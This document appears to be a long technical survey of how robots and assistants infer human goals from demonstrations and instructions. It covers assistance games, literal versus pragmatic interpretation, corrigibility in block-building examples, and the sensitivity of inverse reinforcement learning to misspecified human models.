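α_σ(s) is the value of the robot's plan σ from state s, which here includes what the human wants. T is the probability of moving to the next state s′, and v(a_H) is what the plan has the robot do next if the human does a_H. Malik and colleagues prove that this update still finds the best solution. To model a human who makes mistakes, they replace the maximum with an average over the human's actions, weighted by how likely the human is to choose each one.

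The new method cut the time needed to find the best strategy from 395 seconds to 0.11 in a problem with two ingredients and three recipes. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one handled six in about 0.3 seconds.

In one of the larger games, a sandwich needs two portions of bread and one of meat, and soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot begins with meat, which both dishes need. In the best solution, a human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing. Preparing bread would help make the sandwich, but it could also mean the human wants soup. If the human does nothing, the robot can infer that the human doesn't want soup, because a human who did would have started on the tomatoes.

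In simulation, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human taught in this way, averaged over the kinds of human the robot had trained with. The figure was about 70% when the human was rational but didn't teach, and about 40% when the human also made mistakes. A pilot study suggested that real people do teach when they work with a robot, but Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

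The improved update makes assistance games easier to solve, but they are still hard. Fisac and colleagues point out that POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists don't expect any method to solve all of them quickly. Adding ingredients also slows the new algorithm down more than adding recipes does.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used approximate solutions in *AssistanceZero*, which let them handle a much larger game. Their assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without knowing the design in advance. There are more than 10^400 possible designs, whereas earlier studies used fewer than 20 possible goals. A neural network predicts what the player will do and which blocks belong in the house, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible next moves.

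The assistant reduced the number of blocks a simulated player had to place or break from 200 to 158, while the completed share of the house rose from 71% to 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions, and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built walls too high and the player broke one block, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other blocks above it.

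This assistant learns the best response to a fixed model of how people build. It can use the signals people already give, but the modelled player doesn't adapt to an assistant that can read them. Laidlaw and colleagues gave up the mutual adjustment in Fisac and colleagues' solution so that they could tackle a much larger problem.

### When two goals share a best action

In some games, a robot can get the full benefit of mutual adjustment from one extra round of reasoning. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes these games and explains why a literal robot can fail in them no matter how rational the human is.

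In their example, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the next block and the robot places the last. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

A human who wants the wide shape has to place a block at the side. A human who wants the tall shape can start at the side or on top, since the order doesn't matter, and a literal robot expects each half the time. If the robot's prior belief in the wide shape is b and it sees a block at the side, its new belief is

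b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is an upper limit. A more rational human makes fewer mistakes, but is no less likely to start the tall shape at the side, because that isn't a mistake.

The robot then builds whichever shape it thinks is more probable. Its belief in the wide shape can reach 50% only if b is at least 1/3. Suppose b is 1/4 and the human wants the wide shape. If the human places a block at the side, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises only to 40%, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human places a block on top, the robot puts its block at the side and again completes the tall shape. Lazarski and Fisac call the robot *incorrigible* in this situation because no move by the human can correct its mistaken belief in time.

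The problem arises whenever all the best actions for one goal are also best for another. If the first goal has k best actions and the second has m, a literal robot's belief in the first goal after seeing one of the shared actions can't exceed

m b / (m b + k (1 − b))

In the block example, k is 1 and m is 2. If the second goal allowed more alternatives, the ceiling would rise but never reach 1.

The park example has the same structure, because the pavement is a best route whether the grass is allowed or banned. When b is 1/2, the probability of a ban after one crossing can be at most 2/3, which again leaves at least 1/3 for the possibility that the grass is allowed. More crossings would raise the probability of a ban, but the robot with the blocks has to act after seeing only one move.

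Suppose a robot watches the walker cross once and then lays out a picnic. It chooses the lawn if it thinks the grass is probably allowed, and a paved square otherwise. It starts out 75% sure that the grass is allowed. If the walker takes the pavement, the robot is still 60% sure, so it chooses the lawn. If the grass is in fact forbidden, a walker who knows this can't prevent the mistake, because stepping on the grass would only make the robot more confident.

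### One round of pragmatic reasoning

Lazarski and Fisac's solution starts with a human who works alone and a literal robot that expects the human to work alone. It then adds a second human, who predicts how the literal robot will respond, and a pragmatic robot that interprets actions as coming from this second human.

The second human imagines a literal robot that usually makes the move it thinks best but sometimes slips up. If b is 1/4 and the imagined robot has a β of 1, the average scores for the last two blocks are as follows:

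| | Human starts at the side | Human starts on top |
|---|---|---|
| Human wants the wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Human wants the tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

A sensible human who wants the tall shape is no longer indifferent and starts with a block on top. That makes the imagined robot certain of the goal, and it then gets the last block wrong only 12% of the time, compared with 40% when a block at the side leaves it unsure. A robot that expects the human to choose this way can infer from a block at the side that the human wants the wide shape. As the human becomes more rational, the robot's belief in the wide shape approaches certainty from any prior above zero.

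The same reasoning applies to the picnic. If people are allowed on the grass, the walker has a reason to step on it, because this makes the robot more likely to put the blanket there. If the walker keeps to the pavement, a robot that expects this reasoning will take it as a sign that the grass is off limits and put the blanket on the paved square.

This argument works only if the imagined robot sometimes makes mistakes. With b at 1/4, a literal robot that never made mistakes would build the tall shape whatever the human did, so neither kind of human would have any reason to prefer one move. If the imagined robot makes very few mistakes, the human has only a slight reason. For example, if its β is 10, the better move is worth only about 0.04 points more. A human whose own β is 5 would then choose that move just 54% of the time, and a block at the side would leave the pragmatic robot only 29%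 sure of the wide shape, which is worse than the literal ceiling. If the same human imagined a robot with a β of 1, the pragmatic robot would be about 85% sure.

Lazarski and Fisac show that, below the threshold of 1/3, the human's rationality must grow exponentially with the imagined robot's for the signal to stay clear. In most of their calculations, they use a β of 1 for the imagined robot. This is a reasonable choice for a designer, but it works only if users act as though they expect the robot to make quite a few mistakes.

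They prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies for the whole game if two conditions hold. First, for a human who predicts the literal robot's response, each action must be best for at most one goal. Second, after the human signals the goal, the pair must still be able to earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

Both conditions hold in the blocks example, and in the park example when the routes are equally convenient. If the route over the grass is slightly longer, the walker has to walk farther to signal that the grass is allowed, and the guarantee no longer applies. It also fails if there are more goals than actions, because at least one action then has to signal more than one goal.

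Their algorithm checks both conditions and reports failure if either doesn't hold. Its computation time grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player, so it is fast enough to run while the robot interacts with someone. Lazarski and Fisac validated it without human participants, by calculating the robot's beliefs in the block example for many priors and levels of rationality. Milli and Dragan worry that pragmatic robots depend too heavily on a correct model of the human. Lazarski and Fisac reply that such robots give people more control even when the model is wrong.

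### Do people reason this way?

A study with the roles reversed offers some evidence that people do. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to design small rooms for a player who wanted fruit behind locked doors. The keys looked identical, and the designers could show which door each key opened only by choosing which tray to put it on. Another 50 people saw the finished rooms and judged which key opened which door. In this study, the goal is common knowledge, and the player has to learn how the room works.

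In one room, a key lay on a tray halfway between two doors. Most people concluded that it probably opened door 2. Distance alone didn't favour either door, but a designer with a key to door 1 could have used a tray that was clearly nearer to that door. People make the same inference when they take a pavement crossing as a sign of a ban.

A pragmatic model predicted the designers' choices far better than one based only on walking distance, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.32. For the players' judgments, the correlations were closer, at 0.95 and 0.91, because distance alone was usually a good guide. Ying and colleagues chose each model's settings to fit the same data. They also told players that another person had designed the room to help them, so the results show that people can signal and interpret signals in this way when they know the other person is cooperating.

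A robot can also get past this limit by changing the situation instead of how it interprets the person's actions. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) proposes a robot that steers people toward situations in which different goals require different next moves. The person then reveals their goal by pursuing it, even if they aren't trying to teach the robot.

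### Artificial teachers and learners

The methods above need an explicit model of the other player. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, tried to get similar benefits by training simulated robots without one. The robots learned to arrange three coloured blocks in 35 ways. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together, the blue one is further away, and the goal is to bring blue and green together. Moving the blue block to the green one also brings it close to the red one, so an observer can't tell which pair matters. Moving the green block to the blue one makes the goal clear.

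A naive teacher learned only to reach each goal. A pedagogic teacher also used Bayes' rule to guess its own goal from its movements, and earned a reward when the guess was correct. In 500 ambiguous situations, the naive teacher's demonstrations left two goals indistinguishable 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogic teacher.

The researchers then trained two kinds of learner with each teacher. A literal learner inferred the teacher's goals by considering how it would have pursued each one itself. A "pragmatic" learner did the same, but also earned a reward for recognizing its own goals from its own movements. This use of "pragmatic" is looser than Ho and colleagues', because the learner has no model of the teacher and doesn't assume that anyone is teaching it.

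The table shows how often each learner guessed the teacher's goal, and how often it could reach a goal itself, after 100 or 1,000 demonstrations per goal.

| Teacher and learner | Guessed goal (100) | Reached goal (100) | Guessed goal (1,000) | Reached goal (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 31% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61% | 85% | 76% | 97% |
| Pedagogic, literal | 50% | 63% | 80% | 95% |
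| Pedagogic, pragmatic | 69% | 89% | 85% | 97% |

Changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher when there were few demonstrations, but with many, the teacher made more difference to how well the learner guessed goals. The pragmatic learner with the pedagogic teacher did about as well from 100 demonstrations per goal as the literal learner with the naive teacher did from 500, guessing about 69% of goals correctly and reaching about 91%.

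Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also report that demonstrations roughly doubled learning speed. They compared a pragmatic learner that had pedagogic demonstrations with a learner that had none, so the result doesn't measure the benefit of teaching well or of interpreting well.

These learners had two advantages over a machine that learns from people. Their teachers told them after each demonstration whether they had guessed the goal correctly. The teachers and learners also had similar bodies and training, so asking "how would I have done this?" was a good guide to a teacher's intentions, though it would be a worse guide to a human's.

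### Combining actions with instructions

People who want help usually speak as well as act, and their words and actions can clarify each other. If someone carrying boxes asks you to hold "that door", you look at where they are heading to see which door they mean. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that makes such inferences.

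CLIPS assumes that the person has a goal, works out a joint plan for both of them, carries out their own part, and sometimes mentions important steps of the plan aloud. The assistant then infers the goal g and the plan π together:

P(g, π | actions, words) ∝ P(g, π) × Π_t P(u_t | s_t, π) × P(a_t^H | s_t, π)

Here u_t is what the person says at step t, a_t^H is what they do, and s_t is the state. We have left out factors that are the same for every goal. A language model estimates how likely a person with a given plan is to say u_t, such as "Can you unlock the door for me?" when the plan is for the assistant to open door 1 with key 1. If the person asks for "the red key" and there are several, the assistant favours the one that fits a plan consistent with the person's movements. It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals it still considers possible.

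The formula leaves out the assistant's own actions because the assistant would otherwise treat them as part of the person's plan. For example, if it had stood still so far, it would conclude that the person wants something that requires no help, and go on standing still.

CLIPS assumes that a person chooses words to convey the plan but acts as though the assistant already shares it, so it doesn't interpret the person's actions as deliberate signals. This assumption avoids the nested reasoning of an assistance game and seems fair when people can say what they want.

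The researchers tested CLIPS in 2024 on 30 problems in a two-player version of the maze with keys and gems, and on 25 household problems. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that they want three of each. CLIPS identified goals more accurately and helped more efficiently than inverse planning from actions alone, a literal instruction follower based on a language model, and OpenAI's GPT-4V. The judgments CLIPS made closely matched those of human raters. GPT-4V is now several generations old, so its results don't show how well current models would do.

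### Learners that tell the teacher what they need

A person teaching a robot may be wrong about what it already believes. Some recent systems have the robot provide this information.

Merker and colleagues' coffee-carrying robot, for example, names the feature it is uncertain about before asking for more demonstrations. In their study of twelve people, the researchers also tried having the robot first carry out the task as it currently understood it. On average, only naming the feature led to a better reward function; watching the flawed attempt helped no more than getting no guidance. The experimenters ensured that the robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether it could identify the source of its own uncertainty.

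Part of this gain depends on how the robot interprets the new demonstrations. If it has just mentioned the distance to the laptop, it assumes that people are now careful about that distance and less careful about everything else. It would have no grounds for this assumption without the request.

In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) consider a robot with several teachers. Each teacher shows it two ways of setting a table and says which is better. When a robot chooses its own comparisons, it can expect each answer to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. A teacher who knows the right arrangement can choose a comparison that rules out more. But if one family member has already taught the robot where the mug goes, another may waste time teaching it the same thing.

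Their robot therefore keeps track of what each teacher probably thinks the robot has learned. Before a teacher's turn, it shows them a comparison it has already learned, chosen to correct as many of their outdated beliefs as possible. In simulations with four alternating teachers, the number of rounds the robot needed grew in proportion to the number of features in the reward function. It needed about 1.6 rounds per feature when it chose its own comparisons, 1.1 with teachers who didn't know what the others had taught, and 0.8 with teachers who always knew. When the robot corrected the teachers' beliefs, it needed about 0.95.

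The benefit was smaller in a study of 101 people who took turns with a simulated co-teacher. The robot got closer to the true reward function when it gave these corrections than when it said nothing or only summarized its beliefs, but Mirenzi and Admoni describe the effects as small. People's own teaching was also more effective when the robot gave corrections than when it said nothing, but not significantly more effective than when it gave summaries.

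## When the observer is wrong about whether it is being taught

A robot that treats people's actions as lessons learns quickly from people who are teaching it, but it often can't know whether they are. Milli and Dragan point out that it can mistakenly read a teacher literally, or read someone who is just doing a task as if they were teaching.

When a teacher in the park takes the pavement, the evidence supports a probability of 1/5 that the grass is allowed. A literal robot infers too little from the teacher's choice and puts the probability at 1/3. A pragmatic robot that watches an ordinary walker take the pavement infers too much, putting the probability at 1/5 when the evidence supports 1/3.

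More data usually helps when a robot infers too little from each action, but it can make the error worse when the robot infers too much. In the earlier example, people step onto a safe orange tile unnecessarily 60% of the time when showing the task and 5% of the time when only doing it. Both figures are 1% if orange is dangerous. If orange is safe and someone who is only doing the task plays five rounds without touching it, a literal robot's belief that orange is safe falls from 50% to 45%. A pragmatic robot's belief falls to 1%, because it assumes the person is teaching, and a teacher would almost certainly have stepped on orange by now. An occasional step onto orange pushes the belief back up, but this happens too rarely, so the longer the robot watches, the surer it usually becomes that the safe tile is dangerous. A literal robot watching a teacher does move toward the truth, but more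 slowly than a pragmatic robot would.

### A proof in three steps

Milli and Dragan ask which mistake is worse. They treat the human and the robot as players in a common-payoff game, where both receive the same payoff. This could be the points the robot earns, as in an assistance game, or the accuracy of the robot's guess about the reward function.

The first assumption is that each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects, so no robot could do better than the literal one with an ordinary person, or better than the pragmatic one with a teacher. The second is that a teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as an ordinary person would. This doesn't require the teacher to be perfect.

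If U is the average payoff for a pair, then

U(teacher, pragmatic) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(ordinary, literal) ≥ U(ordinary, pragmatic)

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is a best response to a teacher. The second holds because a literal robot does no worse with a teacher than with an ordinary person. The third holds because the literal robot is a best response to an ordinary person. Therefore, on any task, a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with an ordinary person. The same argument works for any two neighbouring levels of reasoning about each other.

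The ranking also holds in the park example. Each observer's score in the table is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth after one crossing. An observer certain of the truth scores 0, and one that learns nothing and stays at 1/2 scores −0.69.

| Walker | Observer | Average log probability of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Pragmatic | −0.31 |
| Teacher | Literal | −0.34 |
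| Ordinary | Literal | −0.48 |
| Ordinary | Pragmatic | −0.51 |

The last step of the proof depends on the choice of score. It fails if we average the probability given to the truth, because the pragmatic observer then gets 0.70 with an ordinary walker and the literal observer only 0.67. Under that score, honest beliefs are not a best response, because an observer would do better to put all the probability on the more likely rule. With a logarithmic score, an observer gets the highest expected score by stating exactly the probabilities that the evidence supports.

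In Milli and Dragan's own version of the park, a teacher always crosses the grass if it is allowed, so a pragmatic robot that sees one person take the pavement becomes certain that the grass is banned. But an ordinary walker takes the pavement half the time even when the grass is allowed, and the robot will then be certain of a ban that doesn't exist.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof compares two pairs that differ in both the person and the robot. Teachers are easier to learn from, which accounts for part of the gap between the pairs. A designer chooses the robot but not the person, so needs to know how much each mistake impairs the robot's learning with a given person.

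In the park, interpreting a teacher literally worsens the robot's logarithmic score by 0.027, and interpreting an ordinary walker pragmatically worsens it by 0.037. The pragmatic robot is therefore the better choice if more than about 57% of walkers are teaching.

Reading a teacher literally can also be the worse error. In Lazarski and Fisac's block game, suppose the robot starts out 25% sure that the human wants the wide shape, nobody makes mistakes, and a teacher who wants the tall shape always starts on top. With a teacher, a pragmatic robot then averages 2 points on the last two blocks and a literal robot averages 1.5. With an ordinary builder, the literal robot averages 1.5 and the pragmatic robot 1.25. The proof's ranking still holds, but the loss from misreading a teacher is twice as large as the loss from misreading an ordinary builder, so in this case the pragmatic robot is the better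 choice if more than a third of people teach.

So a designer can't use the theorem to choose which robot to build, because the choice depends on the task, how many people teach, and how closely real teachers resemble the robot's model of them.

### The test on real people

Milli and Dragan examined this last question using the recordings of people doing or showing the coloured-tile task. After each demonstration, each of the two robots picked the most probable of the eight reward functions. The robots' models of people used settings that Ho and colleagues had chosen to match human demonstrations.

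As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were showing it. More surprisingly, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one even with people who were trying to teach. That difference was not significant, so the safest reading is that the pragmatic robot did not benefit from correctly assuming that people were teaching.

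The pragmatic robot did outperform the literal one with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so real teachers must differ from the model in some way that cancels the pragmatic robot's advantage. Some people in the teaching group may not have been teaching. The teacher model fit only 70.0% of the group better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate, however, so this explains only part of the result.

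They also tried a model in which a person follows the teaching model on some moves and the literal model on others. An even blend described the teaching group best, but even a blend of 1% of one model and 99% of the other did far better than either alone. This is probably because each model alone assigns almost no probability to some moves that people make, and adding a little of the other model is enough to fix that.

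Giving the pragmatic robot the blended model did not improve its performance. A blend can predict people's paths much more accurately without capturing how behaviour differs from one reward function to another, which is what the robot needs to choose between them. For example, people might sometimes dither on white tiles, equally often whichever colours are safe. A model that allows for dithering will fit their paths better, but it raises the probability of the path by the same factor under every reward function, so the factor cancels out in Bayes' rule. Milli and Dragan suspect that people also depart from both models in ways nobody has identified, which a mixture of the two can't capture.

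This test is limited evidence because it used one task and about 60 people. Its design also kept the literal robot from mistaking people's signals for things they wanted, because none of the eight reward functions gave a coloured tile a positive value.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

A model of people can even predict behaviour better and infer its causes worse. Milli and Dragan prove this with an abstract set of nine observations, which could describe nine guests in a kitchen:

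| | Takes a teabag | Fills the kettle | Grinds beans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants tea | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wants coffee | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In an accurate model, people who want coffee fill the kettle a third of the time and grind beans two thirds of the time. In a muddled model, these two figures are reversed. Both models are right about tea drinkers. The nine guests' actions are four times as probable under the accurate model as under the muddled one.

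Now an observer has to guess what each guest wants from what they do, starting at 50% for each drink. Teabags and beans settle the matter under either model, so only the three guests at the kettle are difficult. The accurate model gives tea and coffee 1/2 each, so the product of the probabilities it gives to the truth is (1/2)³, or 0.125. The muddled model gives coffee 2/3 and tea 1/3. As two of the three want coffee, its product is (1/3)(2/3)², or about 0.148. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, a misprint that would reverse the result.)

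The muddled model wins because its mistake happens to make up for a second error, the observer's bad prior. Twice as many guests want coffee as tea, but the observer started at 50%. If it had started at 2/3 for coffee, the accurate model would have scored 0.148 and the muddled one 0.128. Better models of people are therefore still worth having, but correcting one error and not the others can make a robot's conclusions worse. A designer who wants good inferences should therefore test them directly. Milli and Dragan mention fitting models directly to that goal, but warn that the optimization is much harder.

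### The argument from control

Lazarski and Fisac reply that accuracy isn't the only consideration. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to people's actions, even when its model of those people is inaccurate, which gives people more control over what happens and makes the robot less prone to overconfidence.

In the block game, for example, the literal robot's inference ceiling means that someone who wants the wide shape has no first move that will convey this to the robot. The pragmatic robot can also misread an ordinary builder who wants the tall shape but happens to start at the side, but that builder can avoid the problem by starting on top next time.

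This is a good argument for machines that people use repeatedly, provided that users discover what their moves mean to the machine.

 

The evidence for it so far is thin and entirely theoretical, and nobody has measured how often the pragmatic robot fails people who aren't teaching. Milli and Dragan have data from real people, but the demonstrations were recorded, so nobody could see the robot's mistake and adjust. To settle the dispute, someone would have to let untrained users work with both robots for several rounds and count how often the users get what they want.

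### How far a wrong model can mislead

A model of people can be wrong about more than whether they are teaching. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless when the machine has unlimited data. If it assumes Boltzmann-rational choice, it still learns a reward function with the right best plans as long as the actions people take most often in each situation are the optimal ones, even if people make mistakes much more or less often than it expects. This tolerance disappears if the machine assumes perfect choice.

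Teachers break this condition. If the grass is allowed, the two routes are equally good, but a teacher takes the grass three times in four. A literal robot that considers every possible reward function, not just the two rules, will conclude that the walker likes grass, by about 1.1 units if β is 1. Interpreting a teacher's actions literally can therefore lead the robot to false conclusions as well as weak ones.

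*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how wrong the learned reward function can be, on a scale from 0 (it ranks all plans correctly) to 1. The paper proves that even a tiny error about how actions change the world, or about how much people discount later rewards, removes any guarantee that the reward function's error will stay below 0.5. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also finds that a wide class of models is not robust to these two errors.

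An extreme example shows how a small error can matter so much. Suppose a person gains 990 points for entering a room and loses 1,000 for leaving it one step later. The visit is worth nothing to someone who values the next step's points at 99% of present ones, but 10 points to someone who values them at 98%. If a machine assumes 99% and sees people who use 98% heading for the room, it will infer that the room is worth visiting, even though the true rewards make the visit worthless at the machine's own discount rate. Few real preferences look like this. Skalse and Abate note that excluding such reward functions might restore some guarantees, if the designer can be sure that the true one is not among them.

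Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the reward, but their proof needs a demonstrator whose quirks fall on exactly the actions in the data. Under a further condition, they obtain a reassuring bound:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

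The model's error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The constant c comes from the strong log-concavity condition. Roughly, this condition means that once an action has become less attractive as a reward increases, further increases don't make it attractive again. For example, if you already prefer chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better won't make you switch back to vanilla.

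The bound held in simulations of people who were short-sighted, underestimated chance, or were still learning the task. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and moved the machine's model step by step from near-perfect play toward the way these people actually played. The error in the inferred landing site shrank as the model improved. This is encouraging, but each step moved the model toward behavior the researchers had already recorded, whereas designers improving a model in practice don't know what the correct model is.

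Skalse and Abate object that the bound uses a poor measure of distance between reward functions, since two numerically close functions can rank plans in opposite orders. They also object that it assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. Their bound is nevertheless compatible with the kitchen example, because a more accurate model lowers the maximum possible error, but the actual error can still rise below that maximum.

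*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a wrong guess about how random people are only rescales the learned reward. Mistaking the kind of irrationality is more serious. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rational choice impaired inference far more than the irrationalities themselves did. For example, someone who looks only four steps ahead may choose a poor reward nearby because they haven't noticed a better one further away, and a machine that doesn't account for this will infer that the two are worth about the same.

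The machine may also have less information than the person it is watching. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that clinicians act on information that never reaches the medical record, so sensible treatment can look like a mistake. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the clinician's actions look optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation for the apparent mistake.

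### What a designer can do

The simplest remedy is to have robots interpret demonstrations literally, as Milli and Dragan suggest, and to focus on making them easier to teach. A literal robot still benefits when people show it things, but it learns more slowly from teachers and may mistake their signals for things they want. Skalse and Abate recommend inspecting learned reward functions carefully and combining demonstrations with other kinds of data.

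Another option is to keep several models of the human. In the park, an observer who gives even odds that the walker is teaching, and sees the walker cross by the pavement, assigns a probability of 3/11 to the grass being allowed. On the logarithmic score, this observer does worse than one who knows which kind of walker it is by 0.009 with a teacher and 0.007 with an ordinary walker. These losses are small, but the calculation assumes that every walker fits one of the two models exactly, and the people in the tile experiment did not. A machine also can't learn the right model from behaviour alone, since Armstrong and Mindermann's argument shows that it needs some assumptions to start from.

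A machine with several models also has to act on them. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, had language models build block structures for two speakers, Pia and Lisa, who sometimes left out a colour or a number. The obvious guess about what was missing was always right for Pia but wrong in eight cases out of twelve for Lisa. A correct structure earned ten points, a wrong one lost ten, and asking a question lost five. The better strategy was therefore to guess with Pia but ask Lisa, because guessing with Lisa lost 3.3 points on average, while asking her gained a net five.

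None of the three models did this. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked Pia 11.75 questions per session and Lisa 12, and Claude Opus 4.5 asked 8.5 and 9.5. Yet in a separate test, GPT-5.1 and Gemini reported clearly lower confidence when following Lisa's incomplete instructions. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. People who asked any questions did so in 37% of trials with Lisa and 28% with Pia, even though nobody answered them.

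A robot can also lower its confidence when none of its models fits. Lazarski and Fisac, drawing on a 2018 paper by Bobu and others, mention that a robot which sees actions that make no sense under any goal would typically become unsure and choose not to act. This guards against bizarre behaviour, but not against the mistake in the park. An ordinary walker on the pavement looks exactly like a teacher conveying a ban, so a pragmatic robot has no reason to lower its confidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the related point that a wrong model of behaviour still yields a well-defined reward, but not necessarily the person's own.

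The remaining option is to tell people how the robot will interpret their actions, rather than change the robot. In the block game, it would be enough to tell them, "If you want the tall shape, start on top." If everyone follows this instruction, the pragmatic robot's average score with people who would not otherwise have taught rises from 1.25 to the maximum of 2.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this approach with people who compared pairs of short clips of a vehicle collecting coins on its way to a goal. Some algorithms assume people prefer the clip that earns more points, and others assume they prefer the one with better decisions. Training people to judge by either standard brought their answers close to what the algorithm assumed, without changing what counted as a good result. Rewording the question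 also helped, but only in some cases. When people had to apply the training in a new setting, their answers failed to match one of the standards at all, perhaps because the procedure was tiring.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite evidence that people who believe their answers will train a system often adjust them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it the norms they want it to have. Some people therefore teach without anyone asking them to, so a designer who doesn't tell people whether to teach can't assume that everyone is answering literally.

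Explanations have to address what people misunderstand. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) studies what people infer from watching a machine learn and proposes interfaces that correct common misconceptions, but leaves testing them in live teaching to future work. Wang and colleagues show that, in their model, partners who later discover that their assumptions differ can approximately repair their strategies without recomputing them.

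A designer can't explain anything to people whose behaviour has already been recorded. If a car learns from old traffic footage, the drivers in it didn't know about the car and had no reason to teach it, so the car is right to read their actions literally, as ordinary driving rather than teaching.
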